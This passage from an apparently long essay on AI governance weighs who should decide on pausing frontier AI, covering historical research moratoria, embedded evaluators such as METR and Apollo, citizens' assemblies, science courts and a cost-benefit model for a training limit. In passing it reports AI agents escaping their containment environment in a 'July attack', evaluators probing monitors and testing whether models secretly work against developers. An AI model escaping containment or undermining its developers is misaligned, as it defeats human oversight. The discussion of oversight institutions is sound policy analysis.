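Her argument is strong for cryptography because if researchers find a weakness early, engineers can move to a system that does not share it. But many organisations take years to move, and during that time each new discovery can help attackers as well as warn defenders. Whether a pause helps depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If so, the pause had used up almost two-thirds of the lead in this one area.

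Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument for the research with approval, but they also tightened their own limits, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who should see such work. Academic cryptographers were angrier. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that Anthropic banned all customers from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. He expects large companies to negotiate exemptions while independent researchers lose access to the best tools. Grubbs is a cryptographer and would lose access himself, but people will be able to check his prediction about exemptions.

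### Whether researchers always defend their field

| Case | Leading researchers | Outsiders | What restraint would give up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Asked for a delay, then for rules | A lay board allowed the work | Scientific progress; later, a new industry | A short halt, then steady relaxation |
| Hydrogen bomb | Official advisers opposed it; others lobbied for it | The president ordered it | A possible military advantage | No restraint |
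| Dangerous pathogens | Split | The government paused funding twice | Some laboratories' main work | Repeated changes of policy |
| Mirror life | Called for it never to be built | Governments have done little | A distant project | Voluntary restraint, so far |
| AI code-breaking | Companies reportedly complied; many cryptographers objected | The NSA reportedly asked for a pause | A narrow line of research | Restrictions, with more under discussion |

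In three of the five cases, prominent scientists asked for restraint on something that they or their close colleagues could have built. These cases are a reason to doubt that AI researchers will approve of their field however dangerous it is.

These scientists gave up only parts of their fields, though. Berg wanted to postpone only certain experiments, Oppenheimer's committee still wanted more atomic bombs, and the mirror-life group wanted to keep making mirror molecules. Scientists fought back when outsiders threatened the wider field. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA, but biologists lobbied hard against them and none became law. This history suggests that AI researchers would be more likely to accept a ban on a particular kind of work, such as recursive self-improvement, than a halt to all advances in capabilities. The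 AAAI survey, in which most respondents rejected a broad halt, is consistent with this.

Three out of five shouldn't be treated as a rate. Even if someone had picked the five cases at random from all of science, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These cases are also famous because somebody raised an alarm. Researchers who see a danger in their field and carry on quietly leave no letter for historians to find, so the sample misses them.

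### Whether outsiders always restrict research

Cambridge is the best evidence against many scientists' fear that frightened or ignorant outsiders would shut their work down. A divided council imposed the moratorium, and a board of residents ended it without a dissenting vote after spending 100 hours on the question. This gives some reason to expect that people who study a technology in detail will judge it more or less favorably than people answering a pollster.

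Truman approved development of the hydrogen bomb even though his scientific advisers had called it a danger to humanity. He faced a rival superpower and had strong reasons to go ahead. A government could likewise overrule scientists who want AI development to slow down. Letting politicians decide instead of researchers would therefore remove one conflict of interest but might introduce another, since politicians have interests and fears of their own.

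### Whether restraint is easier when little money is at stake

Mirror life fits this idea closely. Nobody was making money from it, and the scientists who knew most about it agreed quickly. Recombinant DNA fits fairly well, since the delay came before the biotechnology industry existed and the rules loosened as the industry grew. But the rules were also loosened because the evidence was reassuring, so money may have had little influence.

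Restraint can fail even when little money is at stake. Hardly anyone stood to get rich from the hydrogen bomb, but restraint failed because the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other. The pathogen experiments involved only modest research grants, yet their defenders resisted a pause for years, as scientists can be just as attached to their laboratories as investors are to their profits.

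The cryptography case looks like the opposite exception. Some of the world's most valuable companies reportedly stopped a promising line of research because an agency asked them to, at about the time Anthropic was joining the stock market. (Its shares were trading by 19 November, according to a photo caption in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026).) But the research earned them little. According to Grubbs, Anthropic expected its new limits to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus model. How much the people who must stop would lose, whether in money, careers or security, seems to be what matters, and total wealth is a poor measure of that.

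### How AI differs

A halt to frontier AI would require AI companies and their staff to give up much more than any of these scientists did. Berg and his colleagues could return to their other experiments. An AI company that stopped making its models more capable would be stopping its main business, and its staff would lose much of the value of their shares.

Stopping only the dangerous part of AI research would also be harder. A mirror bacterium is a specific organism that a scientist can decide not to build, while general AI capabilities serve both good and bad purposes. Even the narrow limits on code-breaking overlap with other work. Anthropic warned that the limits might block people from designing new cryptography or researching number theory.

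Biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA on a small scale in a sealed laboratory. AI researchers can do this with today's models, though the agents in the July attack escaped the environment meant to contain them. Nobody knows how to safely run an equivalent experiment on a system that could permanently escape human control. AI researchers may therefore find it much harder to get the kind of reassuring evidence that helped biologists relax their rules in the late 1970s.

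In one respect, AI research is easier to halt than DNA research was. By the late 1970s hundreds of university laboratories could join pieces of DNA, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need enormous data centers. If the reports about cryptography are right, the US government got three of these companies to stop a line of research within months, without passing a law. It had no such influence over their Chinese competitors. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

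## Who should decide, and how to use the experts

Amodei's plan for pacing AI, published in September 2026, would give the companies a large part in setting the pace. Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, objected a few days later. He thinks Amodei's worries are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions, since they did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also expects Anthropic, which had already dropped its promise to pause alone, to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather the government act, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

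Amodei's November essay partly answers this. He now wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and limits on speed. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and that people could still sue a company that had obeyed the federal one. This would no longer be self-regulation, but Anthropic wrote the outline, and an interested party can shape a law by leaving things out.

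The best reply to Karpf is that whoever sets the pace will need to know what is happening inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk depends on both the models and how well the company monitors them. Apollo had an interest in saying so, because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, and OpenAI signed an agreement with it seven weeks later. But the July attack supports its argument, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

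This is a reason for insiders to inform the decision. It does not follow that they should make it.

### What companies have agreed with evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company without being on its staff. METR has tried several versions of this arrangement in 2026, with quite different terms.

| Agreement | What evaluators can see | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
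| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | The most capable internal models, and private information about their use | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR with Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Information in categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research and METR with OpenAI, from November | What each agreed assessment needs | Confidential information, and some of what staff tell evaluators |

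In the first of these, a company could leave without any announcement any time before it approved the use of its private information. METR could publish its overall report without the companies' permission, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements.

Anthropic went further in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and that Anthropic wants them to understand its systems as well as it does. An article by Сизов (2026) on a Ukrainian news site, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, but it can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models.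 METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic describes a broader right, covering any non-public information. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements. Anthropic said the details it removed could help other developers go faster. That is a good safety reason, but a company protecting trade secrets would also give it, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive counted.

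OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its head, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November fall short of that. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But if an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

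Another of the four, Goodfire, studies the inside of neural networks. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful to OpenAI, but the public should not count it as outside scrutiny.

### Whether METR is independent

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to, and that a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also thinks that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the AI company's employees earn, they will end up applying for jobs there. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from Anthropic's investors.

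*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more detailed case against METR. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

The criticism about size is weaker because AI can do much of the reading, as it did in the investigation of the July attack. But evaluators then depend on a company's own model.

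METR says it is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former head, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits that this is a guess.

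It is hard to say which way these links would influence METR, because the same donors own part of Anthropic and pay for research on the dangers of AI. Arthur Andersen had a simpler incentive, since Enron paid it about $52 million in fees in 2000.

METR can also afford to pay its staff reasonably well. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, concedes that it has to compete with the companies for talent. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Paying 35 people $400,000 each, the entry-level figure Karpf cites, would cost $14 million a year, so the money would cover their salaries for about five years if METR spent it on nothing else. Those salaries would still be far below the offers that top engineers receive.

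The best evidence for METR is its published work. It called Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research inadequate. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They reported new weaknesses at both companies.

But METR has been frank about its limits. In its report on the four companies, it explains that its work depends on good relationships with them, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing "meaningful oversight". Gyges is therefore right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything,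 and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. I would treat METR as a good source of evidence that lacks a regulator's powers.

A law could supply some of those powers by making access compulsory, having a public agency choose the evaluators, and charging the companies a fee they could not withhold. American banks already fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of their main regulators, in much this way. But legal powers alone are not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

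### Who could make the decision

Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to decide what to do about it. The candidates have different strengths.

| Who decides | Knowledge of frontier AI | Independence from AI companies | Right to decide for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The most | None | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Good, where companies grant access | Partial | None |
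| Government agency | Moderate, unless the law gives it access | Fairly good | Comes from an elected government |
| Legislature | Little | Varies, since companies lobby members | The strongest, within one country |
| International body | Depends on what governments share | Fairly good | Indirect, but covers more people |
| Citizens' assembly | Little at first | Good | Members are typical citizens, but nobody elected them |

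An agency can be independent of the companies and still not be neutral, as the National Security Agency's conflicting jobs show. An agency whose only job was AI safety would have fewer conflicts, but its budget would depend on people continuing to think AI was dangerous.

Legislatures have the clearest right to make a decision that affects everyone in a country, but they are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Legislators can also get the technical details wrong, as Sanders and Casar apparently did in a ban that seems to cover existing models. A legislature could avoid both problems by deciding how much risk is acceptable and having an agency apply that standard to each new model.

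A national legislature cannot speak for people in other countries, who would share the risk. An international body could in principle. But under a treaty led by the United States and China, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, people in Nigeria or Brazil would have little more say than they do now, though a successful halt would protect them too.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, the organisers draw members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations.

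Ireland's assembly on abortion, which had 99 members and a judge as chair, is the best-known success. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. The following year, 66% of voters backed removing the constitutional ban in a referendum. The members had apparently reached a view that the wider public could accept, on a subject politicians had avoided for decades.

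Governments have also tried the method on AI. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the EU Council presidency, brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss Europe's general approach to AI, so their conclusions have little bearing on a halt. The Cambridge review board of 1976 came closer to deciding on a halt, although the city manager chose its members.

A citizens' assembly could answer the question about acceptable risk better than a poll can, because its members would hear about competition with China, and about patients who might die waiting for treatments, before they voted. The result would depend heavily on the organisers, who choose the speakers and word the question. Politicians can also ignore the result. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention unfiltered, but then rejected or weakened many of them.

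### The science court

In 1967, the American physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a different remedy, an institution that would settle disputed facts before politicians decided what to do. It later became known as the science court. Scientists on each side would present their case and cross-examine their opponents. The judges, scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute, would publish what they found to be true but make no recommendation.

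In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea, but the federal government never set up the court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts of a controversy from the values in it, and feared that politicians would treat a provisional finding as final. When the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, the farmers in its path wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line at all, which a ruling on its health effects would not have settled.

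*Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014), which is mainly about courts for complex legal cases, argues that to win public support, a decision-making body must be trusted to get the facts right and must make people feel that they have a voice in the proceedings. Sevier suggests that earlier proposals may have pursued accuracy at the expense of this sense of having a voice. He designed a court that combined lawyers' adversarial methods with questioning led by the court itself. He reports experiments in which litigants preferred this court to other proposals, but their preference does not show that it would be right more often.

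For AI, a science court would work best on a narrow question, such as whether OpenAI has fixed the cause of the July attack. Two teams could examine the same training records and challenge each other's explanations. Both would need the unredacted evidence, so the court would need legal power to demand it. The court could do little to estimate the chance of human extinction, because cross-examination would not produce the missing data. It would also need judges who understood frontier AI and had no ties to the companies or to the groups campaigning against them.

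### How a non-expert can choose between experts

Whoever decides will still have to listen to experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice could use to choose between them: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, what people who assess experts think of them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

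Each of these has a weakness. A novice who cannot follow an argument can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them, but the first may simply be better at debating. Agreement among many experts adds little if they all got their opinion from the same source. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than one.

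Goldman thinks track records may be the most useful of his five sources of evidence for novices judging experts. A novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check a prediction by going outside that day and looking. Similarly, we could ask AI researchers for forecasts that anyone will be able to check within a year or two. A simple way to score each forecast is to subtract it from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and square the result, so a lower score is better. If the event happens, a researcher who said 80% scores 0.04 and a colleague who said 40% scores 0.36.

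Even a good forecasting record covers only questions like those already scored. As the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed, it may not help a novice choose between estimates of long-term risk.

Splitting up the question before calling the experts also helps, because different parts may need different experts. In 1999 a British jury convicted Sally Clark, a lawyer, of murdering her two baby sons. As Sevier recounts, a paediatrician had testified that the chance of two such deaths from natural causes in one family was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring his estimate for one death, 1 in 8,543. Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, but genes or surroundings may put a second child at greater risk. Clark spent more than three years in prison before judges overturned the verdict. The paediatrician was an expert on infant deaths, but the mistake was in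 the statistics, and the court needed a statistician to check that step.

### A two-year limit on training

Suppose a committee of legislators has to decide whether to forbid training runs above a set amount of computation for two years, in an agreement with China that inspectors would enforce. If it asks a row of AI researchers whether they favour the ban, it will learn mostly who they work for and why they joined the field. It can do better by asking for the separate quantities on which the answer depends:

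- *p* is the chance of an irreversible catastrophe without the ban.
- *f* is the share of that risk that two years of research would remove.
- *h* is the chance that both countries comply.
- *u* is the risk added if the other country cheats and takes the lead.
- *D* is the cost of the delay, as a share of the value of a good outcome.

If a ban that fails brings no benefit but still costs the delay, the ban is worthwhile when:

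*h* × *f* × *p* > *D* + (1 − *h*) × *u*

The starting estimates are a 10% risk of catastrophe, a 70% chance that both sides comply, an added risk of one percentage point if one side cheats, and a 1% loss from the delay. With these estimates, the ban is worthwhile if two years of research would remove at least 19% of the risk. The table shows how that figure changes when the committee changes one estimate at a time.

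| Estimate changed | Whom to ask | Share of the risk that research must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 19% |
| Risk of catastrophe is 5% | Alignment researchers, though nobody can measure it | 37% |
| Chance that both comply is 40% | Arms inspectors, chip engineers and specialists on China | 40% |
| Delay costs 2% | Doctors and economists | 33% |
| Delay costs 0.2%, because future generations count | Citizens and their representatives | 7% |

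All the inputs are invented, but the committee can use the exercise to see which estimates to question. If research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, two years would remove 19%, almost exactly the share needed on the starting estimates. The committee would then be close to indifferent, and a diplomat's evidence about China could settle the matter as easily as an AI researcher's.

The committee does need alignment researchers to estimate *f*, the hardest quantity to pin down. It should ask them which experiments they would run and why those experiments need two years, then have a sceptical colleague reply. Some useful forecasts could be checked during the ban, such as whether an outside team will find, within 12 months, the training runs that led to the July attack, whether anyone will build an alignment test that the newest models cannot tell from ordinary work, and how good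 the best model trained below the limit will be. If better algorithms keep making permitted runs more powerful, the committee will have to lower the limit to keep the ban effective.

The committee should also ask every witness what would change their mind. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, so a legislator could ask him which test result would persuade him of that. A witness from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should have to say which result would persuade them that training could safely resume. A witness who cannot name one may still be right, but the committee will have learned that further evidence is unlikely to change their mind.

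Both of these witnesses have an interest in the answer, so the committee should write down what it expects each to say before they speak. If the Anthropic witness then says that two years would be long enough to make a real difference, or the campaigner says that it would not, the committee should give that answer more weight than an expected one. The committee could also put the forecasts in the law, with a review after the first year. If the researchers had missed most of their targets by then, legislators would have a reason to lower their estimate of *f* before deciding whether the second year was justified.
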